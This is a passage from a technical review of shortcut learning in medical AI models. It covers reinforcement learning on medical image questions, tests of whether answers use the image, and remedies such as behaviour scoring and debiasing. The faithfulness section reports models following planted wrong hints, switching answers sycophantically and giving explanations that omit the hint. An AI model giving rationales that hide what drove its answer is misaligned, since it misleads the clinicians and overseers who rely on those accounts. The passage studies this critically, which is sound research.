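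### Rewarding the observations as well as the labels

ChestX-Reasoner, a 2025 model that Berger and colleagues cite as a complementary approach, also begins with supervised fine-tuning, on a mixture of plain answers and answers with reasoning. In the reinforcement learning stage, however, the reward depends partly on whether the clinical observations in the model's reasoning agree with sentences from the radiologist's report. A correct diagnosis with false observations therefore receives a lower reward than one with true observations.

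This addresses a weakness of the ordinary reward, but how much it discourages shortcuts depends on what the reports contain. If a report records only a pneumothorax, a model can infer this from the drain as easily as it can infer the label. If the report also places the air at the top of the left lung and describes a partial collapse, the drain is less useful for predicting the text, and a hospital's metal token would not indicate the side of the chest. The model then has more incentive to use features of the lung itself.

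Even then, the model could base its diagnosis on the token, because the reward checks the observations and the answer separately. The model's benchmark, RadRBench-CXR, has 59,000 questions from three public datasets, including MIMIC-CXR. If a dataset also supplied training images, scores on its questions cannot show whether rewarding observations improves diagnosis at a new hospital.

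## Medical image questions: reinforcement learning and the use of the image

Berger and colleagues blamed reinforcement learning for ChexReason's loss of transfer. Two projects from 2025, which trained on a much wider range of medical images, reached the opposite conclusion, that GRPO prepares a model for unfamiliar questions better than supervised fine-tuning does. But both projects measured only accuracy, and a later study of similar models suggests that accuracy can rise while the answers depend less on the image.

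### Training on one imaging type and testing on the others

In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small general-purpose model that accepts images, on questions from OmniMedVQA. This benchmark has 88,996 multiple-choice questions about 82,059 images of eight types, including CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound and microscopy. They trained a separate copy of the model on each image type and tested each copy on all eight. During training with GRPO, the model generated four answers to each question, and each answer earned one point for the correct option and one for the required format.

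The paper's averages include each model's score on the imaging type it trained on, which was between 92% and 100% for the GRPO models. The last column excludes that score.

| Version of Qwen2-VL-2B | Accuracy, all eight types | Accuracy, types absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1% | not reported |
| GRPO with written reasoning | 69.9% | 66.1% |
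| GRPO with answers only | 72.5% | 68.8% |

The supervised models presumably did at least as well on the imaging type they were trained on as on the others, so they averaged at most 54% on new types. GRPO therefore led by at least 12 percentage points on imaging types it had not been trained on.

Lai and colleagues never state what targets their supervised baseline was trained on, but it probably used labels alone. They criticise supervised fine-tuning for matching outputs directly to final answers, and they describe good medical rationales as too expensive to collect. If the baseline did use labels alone, the experiment compares two ways of learning from correct answers and doesn't test training on rationales.

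Only the imaging type was new in the test. The questions came from the same benchmark, so any pattern in how its writers phrased questions or chose wrong options could carry over from CT to MRI and raise the score without the model using the image. Some of the improvement also seems to come from learning how to answer this kind of question. In a second experiment, the team trained on one kind of question at a time. A model trained only on anatomy questions named the imaging type correctly in 98.6% of cases, compared with 59.9% for the original model. The original model could probably already recognize the imaging type, and training taught it to pick the matching option, since anatomy questions are unlikely to have taught it what an MRI scan looks like.

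### Better answers without reasoning

The answer-only version was rewarded only if it wrote the option and nothing else. When the models were trained on one image type and tested on another, this version was more accurate than the reasoning version in 42 of the 56 combinations. The main exception was ultrasound, on which models trained on other image types averaged 51% with reasoning and 48% without.

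The advantage did not extend to new kinds of question, on which both versions averaged 69.5%. The paper reports a slightly higher average for the answer-only version (75.2% against 74.6%), but these averages again include the kind of question each model trained on.

Lai and colleagues suggest that the model had never learned good medical reasoning, so it relied on patterns from its general pretraining. On unfamiliar medical images, it would then produce false or irrelevant statements and base its answer on them. They conclude that the quality of reasoning matters more than its presence. This is plausible, but they did not rate the rationales or train a version of the model on better ones.

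The result could also occur if simple cues predict many of the answers. Writing several sentences before answering would then only add chances for error, and the higher accuracy without reasoning would not indicate better medical judgement. The reasoning version's responses became shorter during training, which fits either explanation.

### A comparison with rationale training

*GMAI-VL-R1* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the Su and colleagues who studied dementia records) did use rationales in its supervised baseline. The team assembled 10,000 questions from 95 public datasets covering 12 imaging types, and GPT-4o wrote step-by-step reasoning for each. The supervised version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on that reasoning, while the GRPO version received only the questions and answers. The study did not include a supervised version trained on the answers alone.

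| Benchmark | Questions | No further training | Rationale training | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 127,995 | 58.4% | 66.3% | 61.0% |
| GMAI-MMBench, test set | 21,281 | 40.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |
| GMAI-MMBench, validation set | 4,550 | 40.0% | 39.7% | 43.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 20.3% | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| MMMU-pro | 288 | 28.5% | 33.0% | 34.0% |
| MMMU, health and medicine | 150 | 55.3% | 56.0% | 57.3% |

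The team counts OmniMedVQA as familiar, because it has the same distribution as the training data, and the other benchmarks as unfamiliar. Rationale training did better on OmniMedVQA, and GRPO did better on all the unfamiliar benchmarks. The team interprets this as memorisation from rationale training and real reasoning from GRPO.

That pattern depends almost entirely on GMAI-MMBench. GRPO beat rationale training by five questions on MedXpertQA-MM, three on MMMU-pro and two on MMMU, and rationale training also improved on the original model on those three benchmarks. GRPO's 7.7-point lead on the GMAI-MMBench test set is too large to be chance, but the test set may not be external in the medical sense. The team excluded test items from the training data but did not show that the images came from new hospitals or scanners.

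The team also suspects that rationale training did well on OmniMedVQA because the model used shortcuts, but did not test for them. The losses on GMAI-MMBench could have another cause, since GPT-4o apparently had the correct answers when it wrote the reasoning. That would create the same label-knowledge mismatch as in the dementia records.

Reasoning may not explain GRPO's gains either. The GMAI-VL-R1 paper compared prompting the same model to reason with prompting it to answer directly. On the GMAI-MMBench validation set, GRPO raised accuracy from 40.0% to 43.1% with reasoning and from 37.5% to 45.1% without it, even though the model had practised writing reasoning throughout its training. Part of the difference came from responses that grew so long or repetitive that they never reached an answer. On MMMU, accuracy remained higher with reasoning, but by only about four questions.

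### Swapping the image

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured whether reinforcement learning makes a model's answers depend more on the image. They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that another team had released: the original model, a text-trained version and an image-trained version. The text-trained version had gone through reinforcement learning on 23,000 medical questions without images, and the image-trained version had gone through it on PMC-VQA, a set of questions about various medical images. In both cases the reward depended on a correct answer. None of the versions had trained on written rationales.

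The researchers drew 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and asked each question three times, with the right image, a plain grey image and a random image from the same benchmark. They then calculated three measures:

- visual reliance score = accuracy with the right image − accuracy with the swapped image
- blank drop = accuracy with the right image − accuracy with the grey image
- image sensitivity = share of answers that change when the image is swapped

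On VQA-RAD, the image-trained version answered 63 of the 100 questions correctly with the right image, 46 with a swapped image and 44 with a grey one. Its visual reliance score is 0.63 − 0.46 = 0.17, and its blank drop is 0.63 − 0.44 = 0.19. Swapping the image changed 29 of its answers, so its image sensitivity is 29%.

| Version, on VQA-RAD | Right image | Grey image | Swapped image | Visual reliance | Blank drop | Image sensitivity |
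|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 44% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 43% |
| Text-trained | 63% | 51% | 49% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 42% |
| Image-trained | 63% | 44% | 46% | 0.17 | 0.19 | 29% |

Both trained versions reached 63%. The text-trained version gained seven points even with a grey image, so most of its improvement did not depend on the image. The image-trained version gained nine points with the correct image and none with a grey one.

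Zafar and colleagues nevertheless regard the image-trained version as poorly grounded because it kept 71% of its answers when the image changed. That interpretation is doubtful because many questions in VQA-RAD have yes-or-no answers, and a perfect model should give the same answer for two scans of normal livers when asked whether the liver is normal. Image sensitivity also counts changes that don't make answers more accurate. The original model changed 43 answers, but having the right image gave it a net gain of only nine correct answers, compared with 29 changes and a net gain of 17 for the image-trained version. The image-trained version may have been using the image more consistently, although 100 questions are too few to be sure.

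### Where the training questions came from

The evidence of shortcut learning is stronger on PMC-VQA, which supplied the training questions for the image-trained version. This table shows accuracy on PMC-VQA before and after reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Right image | Grey image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | 50% → 57% | 29% → 48% | 25% → 44% |
| VQA-RAD | 54% → 63% | 44% → 44% | 45% → 46% |
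| PathVQA (pathology) | 62% → 60% | 48% → 48% | 62% → 56% |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 60% → 55% | 53% → 45% | 43% → 49% |

On PMC-VQA, accuracy rose by 19 points with a grey image or the wrong one, but by only seven with the right one. The model must have learned to predict answers from the questions and options. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy with a grey image stayed the same or fell, so what the model learned from PMC-VQA's wording did not help there, as expected of a shortcut. Asadi and colleagues showed that a model trained without any X-rays could learn such cues, and this model learned them even though it was trained with images.

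Some of the study's other claims are weaker. The text-trained version scored higher on PathVQA with swapped images (65%) than with the correct ones (56%), which the researchers take as a sign that relevant images disrupted what it had learned from text. But the 95% confidence interval for its visual reliance score runs from −0.21 to 0.05, so the true effect could be zero. Across all four benchmarks, image sensitivity fell from 48.2% in the original model to 39.8% in the image-trained version. This drop is harder to attribute to chance, but it is hard to interpret for the same two reasons as the VQA-RAD figure.

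### Descriptions that don't affect the answer

The researchers also searched each rationale for statements about the image that were not in the question, such as a finding's location or severity. They counted a response as hallucinated visual reasoning if it contained such a statement and its answer stayed the same after the image was swapped.

The rate, as a share of all responses including those without any visual statement, was 38% for the original model, 40% for the text-trained version and 43% for the image-trained version. The image-trained version made visual statements in 70% of its responses, and the answer stayed the same in 61% of those (0.43/0.70). For the other two versions, the corresponding share was 53% to 55%.

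An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the visual statement was false or irrelevant. If neither of two radiographs shows a fracture, a model can interpret both correctly and give the same answer. The measure therefore overestimates hallucination. Most of the hallucination was already present before reinforcement learning.

An individual case is more convincing. The researchers asked both trained versions whether the liver in an abdominal CT scan was normal, and both answered that it was. When they replaced the scan with a chest X-ray, the image-trained version answered that this type of image could not show whether the liver was normal. The text-trained version also answered that a chest X-ray shows the liver poorly, but still described the liver's size and shape as normal.

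### Why the reward allows this

When a model is rewarded for correct answers, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it is based on the image or on the wording of the question. GRPO may also fail to correct a model on questions where the wording is misleading.

Suppose a model answers almost entirely from the text, and the text of one question suggests the wrong option. If all four sampled answers choose that option, they all receive the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. If each answer has a 5% chance of following the image instead, the probability that all four are wrong is 0.95⁴, or 81%, so the model would learn from only about one in five such questions.

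When a question's text is misleading, training favours using the image, because the correct answer scores above the group's average. How much a model learns to use the image therefore depends on how many questions have misleading text and how often the model already uses the image. A training set whose wording usually reveals the answer has few such questions.

### Testing whether the rationale reports the cause

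These image experiments concern grounding, which is separate from faithfulness because a model can use the image and still misreport which part mattered. The two most detailed medical tests of faithfulness used questions without images.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In the first experiment, each model gave up to five reasons for its answer, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only 10% to 12% of the time, depending on the model, which the researchers take as a sign that the reasons were often invented after the fact.

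The researchers in this experiment deleted evidence from the question. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes them as deleting steps from the reasoning, which would make the result much more damaging. In the paper's own example, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. Blacking out "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the other two signs, and the question's next sentence mentions the infections again. A doctor who had relied on all three signs would still reach the same diagnosis.

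The researchers also report that deletions helped more often than they harmed, but this is misleading because it compares percentages of groups of very different sizes. For ChatGPT-5, an average deletion corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones. The model had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, so an average deletion corrected two or three answers and spoiled four or five. Claude and Gemini also lost several more correct answers than they gained.

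### Hints that the rationale leaves out

The team's experiment with hints gives much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. They added a sentence to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. Because the hint was a known cue with no medical content, they could check whether it changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

| Model | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint |
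|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A model that follows such a hint may just be treating it as an instruction from the user. Even so, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini did not mention the hint in their explanations. The researchers searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler mentions, but their manual checks found no errors.

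Not every irrelevant cue had this effect. When the team's worked examples all had option B as the correct answer, the models almost never wrongly chose B on the next question.

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MedOmni-45°*, tested hints on a larger scale, with 1,804 multiple-choice questions and seven models. They wrote seven kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a highlighted option, an appeal to clinical guidelines and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. They made two versions of each kind, favouring different options, so every question could be asked with any of 14 hints or with none.

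The paper measures sycophancy as the share of cases in which a model switches to the hinted option after choosing a different one without the hint. Its formula for faithfulness gives the share of all cases in which the model both switches and acknowledges the hint, so a model that resisted every hint would score zero. The label on the results instead describes a conditional probability, the share of switches in which the model acknowledges the hint. If a model switches in 20 of 100 cases and acknowledges the hint in five of them, the formula gives 5% and the conditional version gives 25%. The reported scores make more sense as the conditional version.

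QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason, had a faithfulness of up to 84%. GPT-4o scored about 20% to 30%, although it was better than the open models at resisting hints. A model can therefore be good at resisting misleading cues without reliably disclosing when they influence it. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model developed for complex medical reasoning, had a poor combined safety score despite its high accuracy. The study did not test the same model before its medical training, so this result doesn't show that the training was responsible.

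Ji and colleagues also report a trade-off between accuracy and safety (a correlation of −0.53), but with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

Models can also leave real clinical evidence out of their explanations. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* builds on work such as *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which estimates how much each detail of a question affects a model's answer and how often the model's explanations mention that detail. On one question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but none of the model's explanations mentioned it.

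### When the rationale does determine the answer

Written reasoning can affect a model's answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) took rationales that two medical models had written about VQA-RAD images and changed one clinical detail in each, such as moving a finding from left to right or changing it from present to absent. They then had the model continue from the altered text as if it had written it. The answer followed the edit in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma, the model family ChexReason was built from.

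When the researchers presented the same altered text as outside evidence, the answer followed it less often, in 33.3% and 55.9% of cases. The result of a faithfulness test therefore depends on how the experimenter intervenes. Both models responded least to changes of side, so a rationale may name the wrong lung without changing the answer.

These results show that the rationale can influence the answer, but not that the image determined the rationale. A model that reports a shadow whenever it detects a hospital's metal token could pass this test, because editing the shadow out of its text would change the diagnosis. Detecting the token's influence requires changing the input. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) did this for chest X-ray questions in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*. According to Bhowal and colleagues, the team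 added a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. The text cues changed the explanations more than the image cues did.

A clinical-sounding rationale is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut. A doctor can reject the diagnosis if the rationale mentions the shortcut, as in the case of the chest drain, but learns very little if it doesn't. In the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, Claude did not mention the wrong hint in 49 explanations, and it had still chosen the hinted option in 39 of those cases (80%), the same rate as when it mentioned the hint.

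None of these faithfulness tests compared a model before and after training on rationales, so such training might still make explanations more faithful. There is little reason to expect this, though, because the rationales used for training usually describe shadows, pauses and symptoms, not shortcuts such as metal tokens or the length of an answer option.

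## Training on clinical observations and altered inputs instead of explanations

A rationale names clinical signs, but the rationale-first loss doesn't make the diagnosis depend on them. One alternative is to train a model only to report the signs and have a second model diagnose from those signs alone. *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring* (Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues, 2026) does this with home videos of children. Other teams changed the model's inputs or its reward so that using a shortcut no longer helps.

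### Scoring behaviour in home videos

Clinicians watched 595 videos, typically about a minute and a half long, and scored 30 behaviours in each. These included imitation, the quality of play and joint attention (sharing an interest in something with another person). Most scores run from 0 to 3, with a separate code for behaviour that the video doesn't show. The team then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro on 400 of the videos to reproduce the 30 scores. The training target contained no explanation or diagnosis.

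On videos of 99 other children, 49 with autism and 50 without, the team measured agreement with the clinicians by weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The average kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones, rose from 0.40 to 0.56, so disagreement fell from 60% to 44% of the level expected by chance. Agreement improved on 27 of the 28 behaviours that the team could compare, most of all on the quality of play with objects (by 0.27), and worsened only on nodding and shaking the head.

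Unlike a teacher model writing rationales, the clinicians do not seem to have fitted these targets to a known diagnosis. The clinicians' overall impressions matched the recorded diagnoses in only 69.7% of cases, which would be hard to explain if they had known those diagnoses.

### From scores to a diagnosis

The team obtained diagnoses both by asking Gemini directly whether a child had autism and by giving Gemini's 30 scores to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The random forest was trained on 7,037 other records of behaviour ratings, from which the team had removed the test children's records.

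| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemini, asked directly | 60.6% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned Gemini, asked directly | 71.7% | 0.69 |
| Clinicians' overall impression | 69.7% | 0.63 |
| Random forest, fine-tuned Gemini's scores | 76.8% | 0.77 |

When asked directly, the original model identified 16 of the 49 autistic children and the fine-tuned model identified 31. False alarms among the 50 others rose from 6 to 10, so specificity fell from 88% to 80%. The paper describes specificity as remaining at 80%.

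Part of the gain may come from a lower threshold for diagnosing autism. If the original model's scores for autistic and non-autistic children followed normal curves of equal width, lowering its threshold until it raised ten false alarms would have let it find about 22 autistic children. The fine-tuned model found 31, so it probably also became better at distinguishing the two groups, even though its training never included a diagnosis.

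The random forest classified five more children correctly than the fine-tuned model did when asked directly for a diagnosis, and its AUC was 0.86. It did significantly better with the fine-tuned model's scores than with the original model's. Honarmand and colleagues found no significant difference between its results with the fine-tuned model's scores and with clinicians' scores. They call the results statistically equivalent, but 99 children are too few to rule out a difference. A logistic regression on ten of the behaviours had an F1 of 0.67, slightly below the 0.69 for direct diagnosis, which contradicts the team's claim that separate classifiers did better on every metric.

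The random forest's main advantage over a rationale-first model is that it never receives the video, so a shortcut can affect its diagnosis only by changing a score.

Gemini could still use the style of a video to help predict the clinicians' scores, because those scores tend to follow the diagnosis, and the share of autistic children varied by source. In the training data, 85% of the videos from the American study showed autistic children, compared with 34% of the YouTube videos and 32% of those from Bangladesh. Labelling every child in the American videos autistic and every other child not autistic would have been correct for 61 of the 99 test children. The random forest was correct for 76, so the source can't account for all of its performance, but the team did not test how much it contributes.

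The test videos showed new children but came from the same three sources as the training videos, in similar proportions, so this was not an external test. Training without any of the Bangladeshi videos and then testing on them would have been one. The study also lacks a comparison model trained only on diagnoses, though the team had diagnoses for the 400 training videos. It therefore shows that a model can learn to score behaviour from a few hundred videos, but not that scores are a better training target than diagnoses.

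### Reasoning from a poor observation

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* that models fail mainly because they misread images. If so, the case for training on observations is stronger. The team gave seven models questions from five medical image benchmarks and asked for either a short answer or step-by-step reasoning. Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark. The average loss ranged from 1.4 percentage points for Grok-4-fast to 14.3 for Hulu-Med, a medical model.

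Wu and colleagues attribute this to a perception bottleneck, meaning that the model misreads the image at the start and then reasons from its mistake. To test this explanation, they gave four models two aids on the SLAKE radiology questions: a box marking the relevant region and a description of the image by an expert-level model.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Direct, both aids | Step by step, both aids |
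|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9% | 66.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 68.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 63.2% | 88.5% | 77.9% |

The team describes the first three results as a reversal, but reasoning led by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is a tie. The aids removed reasoning's disadvantage, but these results don't show that reasoning adds anything. The aids may also have revealed some answers, since a good description of an image often contains the answer to the question.

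Perception errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because reasoning can also lower accuracy on questions without images. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), step-by-step prompting changed MedGemma's answers from right to wrong on 750 of 4,183 medical text questions and from wrong to right on 512, lowering accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. In one case the model correctly identified a poisoning and its antidote, then continued reasoning and chose a drug that would have made the patient worse.

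Wu and colleagues also found that when they blurred the images, removed them or replaced them with black ones, accuracy fell further with reasoning than with direct answers. They infer that direct answers depend more on the wording of the question. If so, reasoning could reduce reliance on a textual shortcut even while lowering the benchmark score. But a model that reasons may also be more likely to detect that the image is missing and decline to answer, which would count as an error and could explain the larger drop.

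*MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models' perception on 398 complex English-language case reports. Replacing the images with doctors' written findings raised the accuracy of nine models by 11 to 19 percentage points, with o3 rising from 64% to 75%. The findings gave the models some of the doctors' judgement about which abnormalities were worth mentioning, as well as more accurate observations. Even so, the size of the gain suggests that accurate observations help these models more than longer explanations do.

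Teaching a model to make those observations is harder than supplying them. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a medical dataset in which half the images were from microscopy, a type the model had underused. It then answered six more of the 398 questions correctly, compared with three more after fine-tuning on an ordinary mix of medical images.

### Rewarding a change of answer

Reinforcement learning can put pressure on a model to use the image without specifying what it should see. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, trained a model called CORAL with GRPO and an additional reward. For each training question, they found a very similar image whose recorded answer was different, and asked the question again with that image. The reward was:

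reward = 1 if the answer to the original image is correct + 0.5 if the answer changes with the other image

A correct answer earns 1.5 if it depends on the image and 1 if it comes from the wording alone. CORAL answers without giving a rationale.

The choice of the other image is a weakness because its recorded answer may belong to a different question. If the first question is whether the liver is normal, an image whose recorded answer is "left lung" may also show a normal liver, and the model then receives the extra 0.5 for a mistake. Some pairs had a similarity that rounds to 1.00, so the model may even have received it for answering differently about nearly identical images.

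On 400 questions, CORAL's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 56.5% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The share of cases in which the model was wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14% to 6%. But CORAL also gave the same answer for the real and scrambled images more often (70% of the time, up from 52%), and its accuracy with no image rose from 35% to 51%. The accuracy advantage of a real image over a scrambled one grew from 12.8 to 16.5 points, but this increase could be due to chance. Training also used data from three of the four test benchmarks, so the gain in accuracy isn't evidence of transfer.

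### Separating patient details from lung sounds

Researchers have tested a remedy for shortcut learning in lung-sound models at a new site. Recordings often come with the patient's age and sex, the recording position on the chest and the type of stethoscope. An existing model called BTS turns these details into text and combines them with the sound to decide whether a breath contains crackles, wheezes, both or neither. If most children in the training data are healthy, BTS can lower its loss by treating youth as a sign of health.

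*Empowering Multimodal Respiratory Sound Classification with Counterfactual Adversarial Debiasing for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2025) introduces BTS-CARD, which adds a small language model that predicts the class from the patient details alone. At test time, the method can subtract some of that prediction:

final score = combined score − α × score from the details alone

Suppose a child and an adult have identical lung sounds. The combined score for "normal" is 2.0 for the child and 1.0 for the adult, and the scores from the patient details alone are 1.2 and 0.2. With α at 1, subtracting the details-only score leaves 0.8 for both patients. The details-only score is the counterfactual part of the method, because it estimates what the model would have predicted without the sound.

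During training, an adversarial network predicted the stethoscope and the chest position from the small model's output, and the researchers adjusted the small model to make that prediction difficult. They also replaced each detail with a phrase such as "age is unknown" a quarter of the time.

They trained on the ICBHI dataset and tested on SPRSound, which contains recordings from children in Shanghai made with a stethoscope not used in ICBHI. The score is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

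| Model | ICBHI score | SPRSound score | SPRSound specificity | SPRSound sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 62.6 | 56.3 | 70.7% | 41.9% |
| BTS | 63.5 | 53.4 | 67.5% | 39.3% |
| BTS-CARD | 64.6 | 62.0 | 82.0% | 41.9% |

Patient details helped BTS slightly on ICBHI and hurt it on SPRSound, as one would expect of a shortcut. BTS-CARD outperformed both comparison models at the new site. It detected the same share of abnormal sounds as the sound-only model but raised fewer false alarms.

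Specificity rose, which contradicts the researchers' explanation for this result. They suggest that the method made the model less inclined to call children healthy, but that would have raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. BTS-CARD may instead have reduced a shift in the model's scores. Every patient in SPRSound is a child and every recording comes from the same stethoscope, so these details can't help to rank the patients. They mainly shift all the scores in one direction, as a marker stamped on every image would.

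The external score was highest with α at 0, when the method subtracts nothing, so any benefit must have come from the changes to training. Training without replacing details lowered the external score to 57.0, and training without the adversary lowered it to 59.4.

The choice of patient details mattered even more. Targeting only age gave an external score of 63.2, while targeting only sex gave 54.8, hardly better than BTS. On ICBHI the two choices differed by 0.3 points, so a developer without external data could not have told which was better. The researchers also report the best result across values of α, which makes the external figure somewhat optimistic if they chose α on SPRSound. They infer reduced reliance on the shortcut from the scores, and did not test whether changing a patient's details at test time changed the prediction.

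### Making each modality predict alone

UniMod, a method by Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *UniMod*, addresses a model's tendency to rely on whichever modality is easier. (This is a different team from the Gu and colleagues who removed images from quiz questions.) It trains a single network to make three predictions, one from the image, one from the text and one from both, and adds their losses:

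loss = loss from both + loss from image + loss from text

The network keeps image and text information separate until the final prediction so that the text-only prediction cannot draw on the image. Additional loss terms make the internal representations of one patient's image and text more similar, and do the same for the representations of patients with the same diagnosis.

The team fine-tuned InternVL2.5-8B to detect glaucoma from retinal photographs and clinical notes, and to detect fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays and radiology reports. The notes and reports often named the disease, so the team first deleted the words or sentences that named it. Each dataset had 7,000 training patients and 2,000 test patients.

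| Training method | AUC, glaucoma | AUC, fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.734 | 0.909 |
| Text only | 0.814 | 0.961 |
| Both, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.716 | 0.908 |
| Both, Gradient Blending | 0.837 | 0.919 |
| Both, UniMod | 0.850 | 0.966 |

Gradient Blending, an older method, weights the losses according to how much each modality overfits. UniMod beat it on both datasets, but on the X-ray dataset UniMod beat text alone by only 0.005.

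The model given ordinary fine-tuning probably memorised its training cases, because its training loss fell to 0.026 while its AUC on new patients was only 0.716. The team blames shortcut learning for this poor result, but reliance on text doesn't explain it, since a model that used only the text should have reached about 0.81 on glaucoma.

UniMod's AUC on glaucoma was 0.736 without the text and 0.813 without the image, almost exactly the scores of the models trained on one modality. UniMod therefore preserved what each modality could contribute, which ordinary fine-tuning did not. But combining two single-modality models might have worked as well. If their scores were normally distributed and their errors independent, the combination would have an AUC of about 0.86. Their errors are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but the team did not include this simple comparison.

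UniMod has not been tested on external data, and each of its datasets came from one institution. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured reliance on a modality but did not identify which cues within it were spurious. The method does not stop a model from learning a shortcut within the image. A model can use a hospital's metal token to lower both the image-only loss and the ordinary loss, so training it to predict from the image alone could strengthen its reliance on the token.

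### What each remedy requires

If developers know the shortcut and can record it for every patient, they may be able to correct for it with little more than arithmetic. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) observes that a model relying on chest drains is overconfident about patients with a drain and underconfident about those without one. It proposes recalibrating each group as if the disease were equally common in both.

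The worked example from the first section shows why this can work. Among training patients with the hospital marker, 90% have the disease, so the marker multiplies the odds of disease by nine. The model therefore gives a patient with the marker but without the clinical sign a 69% probability of disease, or odds of 2.25. Dividing by nine gives odds of 0.25, or a probability of 20%, which is the true probability at a hospital where the marker appears at random. For patients without the marker, the correction multiplies the odds by nine.

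Other researchers also assume the cue is known. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests methods for detecting fluid around the lungs when the shortcut is the patient's sex, which the researchers supply as a second label. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares several remedies on data with a shortcut, using a network trained on the same data without the shortcut as the reference. Developers with real hospital data rarely have a copy without the shortcut.

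| Method | Must the shortcut be known? | Expert work beyond diagnoses | Several data sources for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour scores and a separate classifier | No | 30 scores per video | No |
| Calibration by group | Yes, for every patient | None | No |
| BTS-CARD | Yes, which details to target | None | No |
| UniMod | No, apart from words that reveal the diagnosis | None | No |
| CORAL | No | None | No |
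| GroupDRO | No | None | Yes |
| Fusion with speech markers | No | A list of candidate markers | Yes |
| Rationale training | No | Often none, if a teacher model writes the rationales | No |

Rationale training is convenient by these standards, and putting the label first would avoid the label-knowledge mismatch without extra work. But methods that don't require knowing the shortcut in advance aren't guaranteed to remove it. Nobody would have thought to list patients' shoulder height as a shortcut before DeGrave and colleagues examined their networks, and neither UniMod nor training on a teacher's rationales specifically discourages a model from using it.

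Scoring behaviours requires the most expert work, about 12,000 scores for the 400 training videos, and the disease must have signs that clinicians can list in advance. But developers can check each score against a clinician's and revise the classifier without changing the model that produces the scores. For instance, if long pauses indicated dementia at one clinic and health at another, the second clinic could keep the model that measures the pauses and retrain a small classifier on its own patients. A rationale-trained model would need its training targets rewritten, because the same network both describes and interprets the pauses.
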